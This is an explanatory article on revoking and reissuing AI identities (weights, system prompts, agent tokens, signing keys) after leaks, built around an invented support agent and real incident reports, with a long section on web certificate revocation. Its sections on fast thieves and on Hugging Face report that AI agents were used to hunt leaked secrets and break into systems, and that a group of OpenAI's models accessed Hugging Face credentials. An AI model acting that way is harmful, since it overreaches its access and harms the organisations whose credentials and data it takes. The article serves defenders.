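# Revoking and reissuing AI identities after weights, system prompts or agent keys leak

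## The parts of an AI identity and what revoking them means

An AI identity is the set of things by which people and other programs recognise a particular AI model, agent or running copy of one. It includes the model's weights, the system prompt its operator wrote, the keys it holds and the digital signatures used to verify its files. A thief can copy any of these without removing the original. After a theft, someone has to revoke the stolen credentials and issue new ones. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires, so that nobody accepts it any more. Reissuing it means giving the rightful system a new credential that the thief can neither use nor derive from the old one.

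Banks have revoked and reissued payment cards for decades, and website operators have done the same with web certificates. Both tasks are more complicated for AI systems because one break-in can expose very different parts of an identity. A company can cancel a stolen key in minutes, but it can't cancel a stolen copy of a model, which runs on any computer large enough to hold it.

A credential here is any data that a system presents to prove who it is or what it may do. The issuer grants the credential and can declare it invalid, the holder presents it, and the verifier checks it before trusting or admitting the holder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) takes these roles from existing work on digital identity and applies them to AI agents. Most of the difficulty in revoking a credential is getting verifiers to reject it. After the issuer declares it invalid, a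 thief can still use it until the verifiers learn of this and refuse it.

### One support agent, four leaks

Marlow Appliances, an invented company, sells washing machines. Its support agent, Dot, runs on a model that Marlow fine-tuned on its own repair records. A system prompt sets Dot's tone and lets it refund up to £80 without asking a person. Dot uses an access token to get into Marlow's order system. Customers reach Dot through a phone app, which Marlow signs so that phones can check that updates are genuine.

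A thief who copies the model can run it on rented hardware, search it for customer details memorised from the repair records, and retrain it to drop its refusals, but none of this gives the thief access to the order system.

The instructions are less useful, but anyone who has read them knows to ask for £79. They could also paste the text into another company's model to make a passable imitation of Dot for a fake support page.

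With the token, the thief can send refund orders straight to the order system without using an AI, and the system cannot distinguish them from Dot's. Tokens that give access to AI models are also worth stealing because the thief can resell the access and leave the victim with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes investigators at the security firm Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

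The app is already public, so the secret that can leak is the private key Marlow uses to sign it. A thief with that key can produce an altered app that customers' phones accept as a genuine update. Leaked credentials can also lead to tampered software in other ways. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relates an account from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had issued a key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. After a breach at Fireworks, that key gave access to a store of records from coding agents. The records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's cached copy of an extension marketplace.

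### The basic terms

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output. Anyone who has the weights and the software to run them has the model. A system prompt is text, usually hidden from users, that an operator places before every conversation to set the model's role and rules. An agent is software that uses a language model to act on outside resources, such as an order system. This definition is close to the one in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

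The cryptographic terms follow the *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, also called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a chosen hash, or two different files that produce the same one. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check that they hold the same weights, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but they can't tell from the hash which of them stole the file.

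A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. To digitally sign its app, Marlow computes the app's hash and applies its private key to the result. A phone computes the hash again and checks the signature with Marlow's public key. If someone has altered the app or signed it with a different key, the check fails. A signature does not hide the file. It also does not protect against replay, since an old, faulty version of the app still has a valid signature.

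The phone must also check that the public key is Marlow's. It does this with a certificate, which links a name to a public key. A certificate authority, which the phone's maker already trusts, issues and signs the certificate.

A token is a string of data that a server issues and later accepts as proof of permission. (NIST uses the word to mean the password or device with which a person logs in.) Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A proof-of-possession token works only with a fresh signature from a private key that the rightful holder keeps, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

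*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which decides whether the request is allowed. Even if Dot proves its identity beyond doubt, it may not be authorised to refund £500.

### Four levels of identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts the identities of AI systems into four levels: the model, the configured agent, the running workload and delegated authority. It separates them because people who confuse the levels choose the wrong remedy.

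The model is the trained artefact, including its weights, architecture and training history. It stays the same until someone retrains it. The usual proof of identity is a hash of the weights, often accompanied by a model card, which is the developer's description of the training data, intended uses and test results. The card does not prove that the model now running is the one described. Two deployments of the same weights count as one identity at this level, so Marlow's copy and a thief's copy are the same model.

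A configured agent is the model together with the prompt, persona and tools that make it a particular agent, such as Dot. The proof of its identity is either a hash of the system prompt or an agent card, a file in which the operator publishes the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator writes the card and may sign it, but nobody else vouches for its contents. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can insert new instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without touching the model.

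Marlow may run three hundred Dots at once, all with the same weights and the same prompt. Each is a separate workload, meaning one running process on one machine. Operators tell workloads apart with short-lived certificates or signed tokens, commonly under a standard called SPIFFE. Before issuing one, the SPIFFE software checks the requesting process's user account, the hash of the packaged software it started from, and the details of the cloud machine it runs on. Only a process that matches a registered description receives the certificate or token, which keeps a rogue program on the same machine from getting Dot's. As Ramil and colleagues point out, this check establishes which container is running but not which weights are running inside it.

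Delegated authority is what a system may do on behalf of a person or an organisation. The usual proof is an access token under OAuth, the common web standard for letting a program act for a user. A well-made token names the customer and the agent in separate fields, which lets the order system distinguish Dot from the customer it is acting for. South uses the term impersonation for an agent acting indistinguishably from its user, and wants delegation to replace it. If the token names Dot separately, Marlow can withdraw Dot's permission after a leak and leave the customer's own login alone. Otsuka and colleagues do not treat delegated authority as a fourth category alongside models, agents and workloads, because any of the three can carry it.

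*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that makes revocation finer still by cancelling single links in a network of grants. Access to a shared agent continues as long as one independent path of authorisation to it remains valid.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identity holders, while 45.6% used shared keys for them. When several agents share a key, revoking it because one agent is compromised also locks out the others.

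Instead of the four levels, Ramil and colleagues divide an agent's identity into algorithm, behaviour, cryptographic identity and delegation. The main difference is behaviour. They want verifiers to measure how an agent performs over time and compare the results with its declared model, because otherwise an attacker who controls the issuer could swap the model and certify the replacement. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a signal of identity because the same prompt can lead to different actions on successive runs. That objection seems too strong for crude swaps, since a statistical comparison over many runs does not need identical outputs. But the dispute hardly matters for stolen weights. A thief's unmodified copy of Dot has the right hash and, given the same prompt, behaves as Dot does, so a verifier can't tell from either whose computer it is running on.

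### Names, credentials and traits

An identifier is a name. NIST requires that it belong to a single entity within a given context and never pass to another. A credential is a replaceable proof that the holder may use the name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from SPIFFE. The name spiffe://corp/agents/procurement can stay in use for as long as the company has a procurement agent, but the document that proves the agent may use it is valid for minutes, so a thief who steals the document can use the name only until the document expires.

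A trait is what the thing is. Dot's weights and prompt are traits in this sense, as a fingerprint is a trait of a person. Marlow can change them, by retraining the model or rewriting the page, but then it has changed Dot and not merely Dot's papers. (Biometric systems face the same trouble with fingers, and one answer is to store replaceable templates in place of the trait.)

People often use a trait as a credential, typically by treating the hash of an agent's files as its identity. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* why this fails. An operator can install the same files twice, or restore them after a revocation, and the hash is the same each time. If permission is attached to the hash, a revoked agent regains its authority as soon as someone reinstalls it. In their design, every installed generation of an agent gets a new number and its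 own record of permissions. Even if an operator restores an identical copy of an old version, it counts as a new generation and needs a new decision about what it may do.

Zhu and Wang prove that, under stated assumptions, revoked authority stays revoked in this scheme. The most important assumption here is that every protected action passes through a checkpoint that consults the current records. Marlow's refunds can meet that condition, but a copy of Dot answering questions on a thief's computer passes through no checkpoint, so the proof does not cover it.

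### Suspending, revoking, reissuing and removing

NIST sets out what an issuer should do when a person's password, key or login device is lost or stolen. The rules are about people, but their distinctions also apply to AI identities.

To suspend a credential that may have leaked, the issuer temporarily stops accepting it. The issuer restores it if the holder logs in by another valid means and asks for it back. Suspension is useful during the hours when nobody yet knows whether Dot's token has leaked.

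Revocation, which NIST also calls invalidation, removes the link between a credential and its account. The account continues to exist, and a thief still has the stolen security key or token, but can no longer use it to get into that account. NIST's guidance for doubtful cases is that leaving a compromised credential in force usually does more harm than revoking a sound one by mistake. For Marlow, a mistaken revocation would mean an afternoon without automated support, while leaving a compromised credential in force would mean an afternoon of refunds to strangers.

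Reissuance attaches a new credential to the same name, so that Dot can go back to work. It is a separate act from revocation. If Marlow activates the new Dot before it revokes the old one, both can issue refunds in the meantime. Zhu and Wang prevent this overlap with a single replacement step, in which the old generation loses its authority at the moment the new one gains it.

Permanent removal ends the identity. Marlow retires the name Dot, cancels every credential attached to it and issues no replacement. A company may do this without a theft, for instance when it closes a product. Removal does not delete copies that someone has already taken. Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to analyse how customers used its AI features. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the company deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks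 warned Notion that intruders might already have accessed customer data. The deletion could not remove any copies the intruders had made, and Notion advised affected customers to treat their chat transcripts as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into them.

### Two tests for a stolen part

How much revocation can achieve for a stolen part of an AI identity depends on two tests. The distinction test is whether verifiers can tell the old credential from the new one. If they cannot, they must either accept both, which admits the thief, or refuse both, which shuts out the rightful holder. The consent test is whether the stolen part still works without any verifier's consent. If it does, the thief can keep using it, and revocation can only stop others from trusting it.

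| Stolen part | Can verifiers tell the old one from the new? | Does it still work without any verifier's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if they can check which weights are running | Yes, on any suitable hardware |
| System prompt | The operator can, by comparing texts or hashes; outsiders seldom can | Yes, as knowledge of the rules and as instructions for another model |
| Access token | Yes, if the issuer gives the new token a different value | No, a server has to accept it |
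| Private signing key | Yes, once they have the new public key | It makes signatures, but these have no effect until a verifier accepts them |

For weights, the distinction test depends on what the verifier can see. New weights have a new hash, so Marlow could tell its business partners to deal only with the new version. A partner who receives only Dot's replies can't check the hash and would need attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software, and possibly which model, is running. Even with attestation, anyone who holds the old model can keep using it. A model fingerprint, a behaviour that lets an owner recognise a copy, may help Marlow prove where the copy came from, but it doesn't stop the copy from running.

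Keys and tokens do better on the consent test, and their designers can improve the result before any theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a Google Cloud agent service that ties each agent's identity to a trusted runtime environment so that agents cannot reuse stolen credentials. But a private key can also decrypt files, and a thief who already has both the key and the encrypted files can read them without anyone's permission. Similarly, after a token is revoked, the thief still has whatever they fetched with it while it was valid.

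The Fireworks breach exposed both credentials that could be revoked and model weights that could not. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's updated bulletin, the intruders accessed secret keys, dataset fragments and incomplete model weights belonging to a small number of customers. Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, so servers could refuse the old ones. Weights can run without a server's approval, and how much the intruders can do with theirs depends on how much of the model is missing.

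## Finding what leaked and deciding what to revoke first

A company that discovers a break-in seldom knows at once which credentials the intruder copied, so it starts by listing the secrets the intruder could have reached. It then looks for every copy of those secrets and every program that depends on them, blocks the issue of new credentials, and revokes the old ones. All of these steps rely on logs, so the company has to save them before it wipes or rebuilds any machine.

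Suppose an intruder gets into the server Marlow uses to launch new Dots. Marlow needs to list the files that server could read, the other machines it could log in to, and the secrets in its memory at the time. The list might include Dot's token for the order system, a password for the repair database and the key that registers new Dots. The weights belong on the list too if the server could read them, but Marlow can't cancel a stolen copy, so it should revoke the credentials first.

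### Copies and dependants

One secret usually exists in many places, and a thief needs only one copy. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, analysed what a piece of malware had harvested from 6,943 machines. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), found that each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as configuration files, build outputs and tool caches. Hiding a copy doesn't revoke the secret, and some credentials that GitGuardian found in publicly readable stores of packaged software still worked after the owners had closed the stores to the public.

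A credential's dependants are the programs that stop working when it does. *Service Account Credential Rotation* (McDaniel, 2026) lists eight things to establish before replacing a program's credential: whether it still works, how far it has leaked, what it can reach, which programs depend on it, which vault (a server for storing secrets) holds it, where the other copies are, who owns it, and how to undo the change. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for answering these questions, but the list is sensible without the software. After a theft, undoing the change means accepting the stolen credential again, so Marlow would do better to prepare a second replacement than plan to restore the old key.

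### Why enrolment keys come first

An enrolment key is a credential that can create or register further identities, like the one that registers new Dots. If Marlow starts by revoking the tokens of its three hundred running Dots, a thief with the enrolment key can register another, and the order system will accept it because its token comes from Marlow's own issuer. The thief can do this again after every revocation, so Marlow has to disable the enrolment key before it revokes individual identities.

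Disabling the key may not cancel the identities the thief has already made with it. To find those, Marlow goes through the issuer's log from the earliest moment the thief could have held the key and checks each registration against the Dots it launched. It revokes any that don't match. If the log is missing, or the thief could have edited it, Marlow has to revoke every identity issued since that moment, including those of its own Dots.

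Blocking issuance also disrupts the legitimate system. If Dot's tokens last an hour and no copy of Dot can renew them, the whole support service goes offline within the hour. Marlow can avoid this by creating a new enrolment key on a clean machine before then.

Azure API Management is a Microsoft service that passes requests between companies' programs and stores the credentials they need. According to KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List* (2026), a flaw in the service let outsiders perform administrative operations without permission, including operations on the stored secrets. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 19 November 2026, a day after identifying it, but the fix did not cancel credentials that intruders might already have read. On 4 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting and told owners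 to replace the affected secrets and look for misuse. After an owner pastes a new key into the service, the old one keeps working until whoever issued it revokes it.

### Acting without proof of theft

Microsoft told those customers that an intruder could have reached their secrets, but it had not established in each case that one had. Such uncertainty is common because many systems keep no record of who read a file, and few could show that someone copied a key out of memory. A clean log is therefore weak evidence that a key is safe. In its general guidance on secrets, Microsoft advises customers to treat any secret that a scan finds in their code as compromised, and to revoke and replace it immediately. NIST's rule for doubtful cases supports the same approach.

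Unproven exposure is often enough reason to revoke a credential. Suppose an afternoon without Dot costs Marlow £2,000, and a thief with Dot's token could take £40,000 in refunds. By this rough calculation, revoking the token is cheaper whenever the chance of theft is above 5% (£2,000 ÷ £40,000). The possible loss from an enrolment key is larger, so the threshold is lower. Marlow could reasonably wait for better evidence about a key that opens only a test account.

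There is a serious case for delaying revocation. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article from GitGuardian, whose business is getting leaked keys replaced, recommends revoking last. Its recommended order is to issue a replacement, store it in a vault, switch every dependent program to the vault, watch for failures, and only then revoke the original and confirm that it no longer works. Microsoft's instructions for the Azure flaw follow much the same order, revoking the old credential only after the new one has been created, installed and tested.

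The risk of revoking last depends on how long the replacement takes. If Marlow can switch Dot to a new token in twenty minutes, a thief can use the old one for twenty more minutes. If Marlow needs three weeks to find every program that uses an old database password, the thief can use that password for three more weeks. Revoking last is reasonable for a key with no sign of misuse and a short, known list of dependants. It is hard to defend for a key that someone is already abusing or that can create other identities, even if revoking it at once causes an outage.

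### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until verifiers no longer accept it. It ends when the credential expires or when revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

exposure window = min(L, D + C + P)

L is the credential's remaining lifetime when it is stolen. D is the detection time, from the theft until the owner notices. C is the decision time, from then until the issuer revokes the credential. P is the propagation time, from revocation until verifiers act on it.

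Suppose Marlow detects a theft after two days, takes four hours to decide what to revoke, and needs another two hours for the revocation to reach every verifier. Revocation then takes full effect 54 hours after the theft. The table applies these figures to three kinds of credential.

| Stolen credential | Remaining lifetime | Revocation takes effect after | Exposure window | Window if nobody notices the theft |
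|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | At most 1 hour | 54 hours | At most 1 hour | At most 1 hour |
| Six-day certificate, stolen when new | 144 hours | 54 hours | 54 hours | 6 days |
| Key without expiry | Unlimited | 54 hours | 54 hours | Unlimited |

The token expired about two days before Marlow noticed anything, so revoking it would achieve nothing. The certificate and the permanent key have the same 54-hour window, unless the certificate has less than 54 hours of its six-day lifetime left when the thief takes it. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the six days, the chance of this is 54 ÷ 144, or 37.5%. In those cases the window averages 27 hours, which brings the certificate's overall average down to about 44 hours, ten fewer than the key's. Expiry helps far more when nobody notices the theft, or when verifiers never learn of the revocation, because the certificate still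 stops working at the end of its six days, while the key keeps working indefinitely.

The calculation also suggests that Marlow should focus on detecting leaks faster. Even if it decided instantly, the permanent key would stay exposed for 50 hours, because detection takes up most of the window. Halving the detection time would shorten the exposure by a day.

These windows hold only if the thief can't obtain any more credentials. A thief with an enrolment key could register a new identity 53 hours after the theft, just before the key stops working. If that identity comes with its own six-day certificate, the thief has access until hour 197, more than eight days after the break-in, unless Marlow finds the certificate and revokes it. An intruder who is still on Dot's machine can also steal each new token as it arrives. The window for a whole break-in therefore lasts until the last credential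 that the thief took or made stops working.

### Fast thieves and slow owners

Even a one-hour window can be too long. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents run hacking tools, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. A program uses such a secret to obtain access tokens, so a thief who has the secret can still request new tokens if only the existing ones are revoked.

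The secrets they found were still valid. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw them used from a single internet address to sign in to other organisations' systems. In one case the attackers took credentials and data from the victim's cloud storage and used the victim's AI services. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, gives timings from the Microsoft report. In one intrusion, an agent began extracting data from the victim's vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. The article also cites an FBI alert about ARTEX that describes some intruders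 going from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Even with instant detection, Marlow's four-hour decision would have been too slow to stop an intrusion that fast.

Many owners leave leaked keys working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public GitHub repositories in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. Just over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, so fewer than a tenth of the surviving secrets stopped working during 2025. The share still working was 66% for secrets leaked in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Most owners who don't revoke a leaked key fairly soon seem never to revoke it.

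GitGuardian sells tools for finding and replacing leaked secrets, so it benefits from an alarming figure. The sample also leaves out any key that its owner cancelled before GitGuardian could confirm that it worked, so the 64% is not a share of all leaked secrets. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are harmless because they open only test accounts or other things of little value. Even if that estimate holds for the 2022 sample and every harmless secret in it still works, more than half of the sample would be both valid and worth stealing.

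GitGuardian attributes the delay to the fact that no one person knows enough to act. A security engineer can see that a key works but can't tell which services will fail without it. The developers who could tell receive an alert with a file path and a type of secret, and they have other work to do. This sounds right for large companies, but it explains less about small public projects, where the person who leaked the key is often the only one who uses it.

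Telling the owner about a leaked credential may not help much. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian examined a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them to trusted web certificates. Of those certificates, 2,600 were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which had issued the certificates and could revoke them, and this led to every affected certificate being revoked. Someone who finds another party's leaked credential should probably contact the issuer as well as the owner.

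### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company revoked and replaced those credentials, then began replacing a wider set of secrets as a precaution. It also recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, although it had not yet established whether any customer data was affected.

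Leaving the last part to users was a compromise. Hugging Face could have cancelled every user's token itself, but that would have broken any program that relied on one without warning its owner. A recommendation avoids those outages but works only if people follow it, and GitGuardian's experience with alert emails gives little reason to expect that they will.

To find out which credentials the intruder had touched, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.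 Logs of a theft often contain the stolen secrets, and sending them to an outside service creates another copy that could leak.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) dates their attack to 9–13 July, so the credentials that Hugging Face had revoked by its announcement on 16 July were exposed for a week at most. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which should speed up detection.

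OpenAI was slower to work out what had happened. It began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If Hugging Face had waited for that request, the window could have lasted eleven days.

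## Making verifiers reject a revoked certificate

Marlow can cancel Dot's token quickly because Marlow owns the order system that checks it. A web certificate is harder to cancel because other people's browsers verify it, and the certificate authority can't contact them directly. In the exposure-window example, a revocation took two hours to reach every verifier. On the web it has often taken a week, and some browsers never receive most revocations.

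Suppose a thief copies the private key of Marlow's support website. The site sends the matching certificate to every visitor, so the thief can run a fake copy of the site that browsers accept as genuine. The thief then takes control of the Wi-Fi in a café and redirects anyone who tries to open the real site. Marlow reports the theft and the certificate authority revokes the certificate, but a customer's browser in the café still has to receive that information.

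### Published lists

Revoking a certificate does not change the certificate itself. The authority adds its serial number to a revocation list, then signs and publishes the list. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains that the browser finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and date, and looks for the serial number. An authority must never reinstate a certificate by taking it off the list, so Marlow needs a new certificate with a new serial number and, after a theft, a new key as well.

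Lists protect privacy because the browser downloads the whole list, so the authority can't tell which site the user is opening. But a revocation can take days to reach browsers. One list that APNIC examined, from the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt, held 1,562 serial numbers and was valid for nine days. A browser that saved a copy just before Marlow's revocation could go on accepting the stolen certificate for nine days. The lists are also large. *CRLite*, an article by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, puts their total size for the whole web at 300 MB. Few users would wait for a list to download before each new site opened, so browsers mostly skipped the check, and a revoked certificate then worked until it expired.

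### Asking the authority

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, replaced the list with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that number. The standard lets an authority return it even for a number it never issued.

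When a browser asks a certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked, the answer is short, but the browser has to get it before the page loads. Mozilla found that this query delayed the connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. The query also shows the authority the user's IP address and which site they are opening. Browsers usually send it unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read it too.

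The answer can also be days old, because authorities save money and time by preparing answers in advance and letting other servers store copies. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular authorities and found that their answers were valid for about seven days. Industry rules allowed validity periods from eight hours to ten days. The customer's browser could therefore ask about Marlow's certificate on Thursday and receive a "good" answer signed on Monday, before the theft.

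### When the query fails

If no answer arrives, the browser can refuse the connection (a hard fail) or accept the certificate anyway (a soft fail). Browsers chose the soft fail because many authorities' servers were slow or unreliable when browsers began sending queries in large numbers. Queries also fail on hotel and airport networks that block everything until the user logs in. With a hard fail, an outage at one authority would have blocked access to every site that used its certificates, and an attacker could have caused such an outage by flooding the authority's servers.

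A soft fail offers no protection in the situation where revocation matters. The thief in the café needs control of the customer's connection to use the stolen certificate at all, and with that control the thief can also drop the browser's query. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

A soft fail could still stop a thief who diverts visitors without controlling their connection, for instance by altering the records that translate Marlow's web address into a server's location. But someone who can alter those records can usually get a new certificate for the site, so they have little need for the stolen one. APNIC quotes Adam Langley, a Google engineer, who argued about fifteen years ago that online checking stops no attacks and only slows browsing. Google removed online checking from Chrome in 2012.

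### Stapled answers

With stapling, Marlow's server periodically fetches the authority's signed answer on whether the certificate is revoked and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to query the authority, so the authority learns nothing about visitors and the page loads without the extra wait.

Stapling alone does not stop the thief, who can leave the answer out. A later addition called Must-Staple mostly fixed this with a mark in the certificate that requires browsers to refuse the connection unless a current answer comes with it. The thief can still attach the last "good" answer from before the revocation until it expires, about a week later.

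With Must-Staple, Marlow's own site goes down if its server fails to fetch an answer in time. The most popular web server programs handled stapling badly enough to make this a real danger. Firefox supported Must-Staple, but Chrome and Safari never did. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, gave the poor server software and limited browser support as background to Let's Encrypt's decision to drop Must-Staple.

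### Let's Encrypt closes its status service

Let's Encrypt, which issues more web certificates than anyone else, shut down OCSP on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Let's Encrypt did not record who asked about which site, but it could have done so by accident, or a government could have forced it to. The other reason was the work of running the service, which at its peak in early 2025 handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second.

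In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to make OCSP optional and certificate revocation lists mandatory.

Let's Encrypt stopped putting the service's address into new certificates in May 2025, then waited more than 90 days before closing the service, by which time every certificate that contained the address had expired. Even so, Aas warned that software other than browsers might fail when it received a certificate with no address to query. Anyone retiring a status service for agents should expect the same trouble from forgotten programs.

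### Sending the whole list to the browser

If browsers can't fetch revocation lists on demand, their makers can collect the lists and send out the contents in advance. Google does this for Chrome, but according to Mozilla, Chrome's daily set of about 600 kB covers only some 35,000 of the web's four million revoked certificates, or about 1%.

Marlow's stolen key might be among that 1%. Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, a paper on Firefox's alternative, cites a Chrome engineer's 2024 statement that Chrome should block certificates within 24 to 48 hours if the authority lists a compromised key as the reason. Marlow should therefore make sure its authority records that reason. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, and Mozilla suspects that some certificate owners preferred not to advertise a security problem.

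Firefox's system, CRLite, covers all the revocations that authorities publish, in a compressed form. Mozilla's servers gather the known certificates from public logs, where authorities record what they issue, and gather the revocations from the authorities' lists. On 31 October 2024 this came to 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The servers then build a test in two stages:

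1. The first stage stores about six bits for each revoked certificate. Every revoked certificate passes this stage, but so does roughly one valid certificate in 64, by chance. That lets through about 14 million valid certificates.
2. The second stage stores one bit for each of the roughly 23 million certificates that passed, to separate the revoked ones from the chance matches.

Together the two stages need about 75 million bits (6 × 8.7 million + 22.7 million), or 9.4 MB. The result is correct for every certificate in the collection, because Mozilla knows all the valid certificates in advance and can check which ones pass the first stage by chance. Mozilla needs the public logs to do this.

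The file can be made smaller still because some authorities revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others. Schanck built the test separately for each authority and joined the results, which reduced the file to 7.0 MB. If every possible set of r revoked certificates among n were equally likely, an exact record would need at least about n × H(r/n) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 8.8 MB for these figures.

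Schanck's 2025 paper reports, from data collected in late 2024, a download of 6.7 MB every 22 days, with updates averaging 26.8 kB every six hours in between, or around 410 kB a day. The 26.8 kB figure depends on a compression method that Firefox did not yet support, so users were fetching about 54 kB per update. The files held information on 93% of the certificates that users of Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version, encountered. Another 5% of checks involved certificates missing from the files, probably very new ones or ones from companies' private authorities. In the remaining 2%, the user had not downloaded the files.

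Mozilla has since turned CRLite on for all desktop users, beginning with Firefox 137. The average user downloads about 300 kB a day, and updates arrive every 12 hours. Connections also became faster because the browser waited for fewer OCSP responses.

This answers Langley's objection to the soft fail. The thief in the café can block the browser's next update, but the revocations from earlier updates are already on the customer's laptop.

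### The view that revocation cannot work

In an April 2026 APNIC article, Geoff Huston called revocation a failure and cited a small test as evidence. He obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it the same day and confirmed that it was on the published list of revoked certificates. When he opened the site in Firefox, Chrome and Safari 48 hours later, all three accepted the certificate.

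Chrome's result is unsurprising because Google sends out so few revocations. Firefox's is harder to explain. CRLite is weakest on new certificates, because Mozilla typically allows 24 hours for the public logs to catch up before it treats a certificate as covered, and another 12 hours may pass before the next update. The total is about 36 hours, which is still less than 48. Huston did not establish the cause. A single certificate can't show how often CRLite misses a revocation, but the result is reason enough for Marlow to test its own revocations in several browsers.

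Huston's broader complaint is that revocation is too slow. An intruder can finish in minutes or hours, while every method of revocation reports a certificate's status at some time in the past. He is right, and CRLite doesn't change this. A 12-hour update would have come far too late to stop the ARTEX attackers. Revocation is still worth having against slower thieves and anyone who finds or buys the key later. GitGuardian's retests showed that leaked keys often keep working for years, which leaves plenty of time for someone else to get them.

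### Letting certificates expire

Langley proposed issuing certificates that last only a few days. An authority could then revoke one by declining to renew it. The browser only has to read the expiry date, which doesn't reduce privacy or add delay, and works even if the thief blocks every other connection. But the website must renew its certificate on time or go offline.

Huston wrote that he knew of nobody who had tried this, but Let's Encrypt had already made such certificates available to everyone. McPherrin (2026) announced them in January in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. They last 160 hours. McPherrin argues for them because revocation is unreliable, which leaves many browsers and other programs exposed until a stolen certificate expires. Google's certificate authority also lets customers choose a lifetime of a few days, according to Helme's *Blink and you'll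 miss them*.

Six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default. In late 2026 its default lifetime is still 90 days, and the vast majority of its certificates last that long. The dates in the table come from McPherrin's announcement and from Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* and *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

| From | Which certificates | Lifetime |
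|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Let's Encrypt, on request | 160 hours |
| 13 May 2026 | Let's Encrypt, on request | 45 days |
| 10 February 2027 | Let's Encrypt, default | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | Let's Encrypt, default | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | All publicly trusted authorities | At most 47 days |

Let's Encrypt announced the 64-day certificates for its test system on 14 October 2026.

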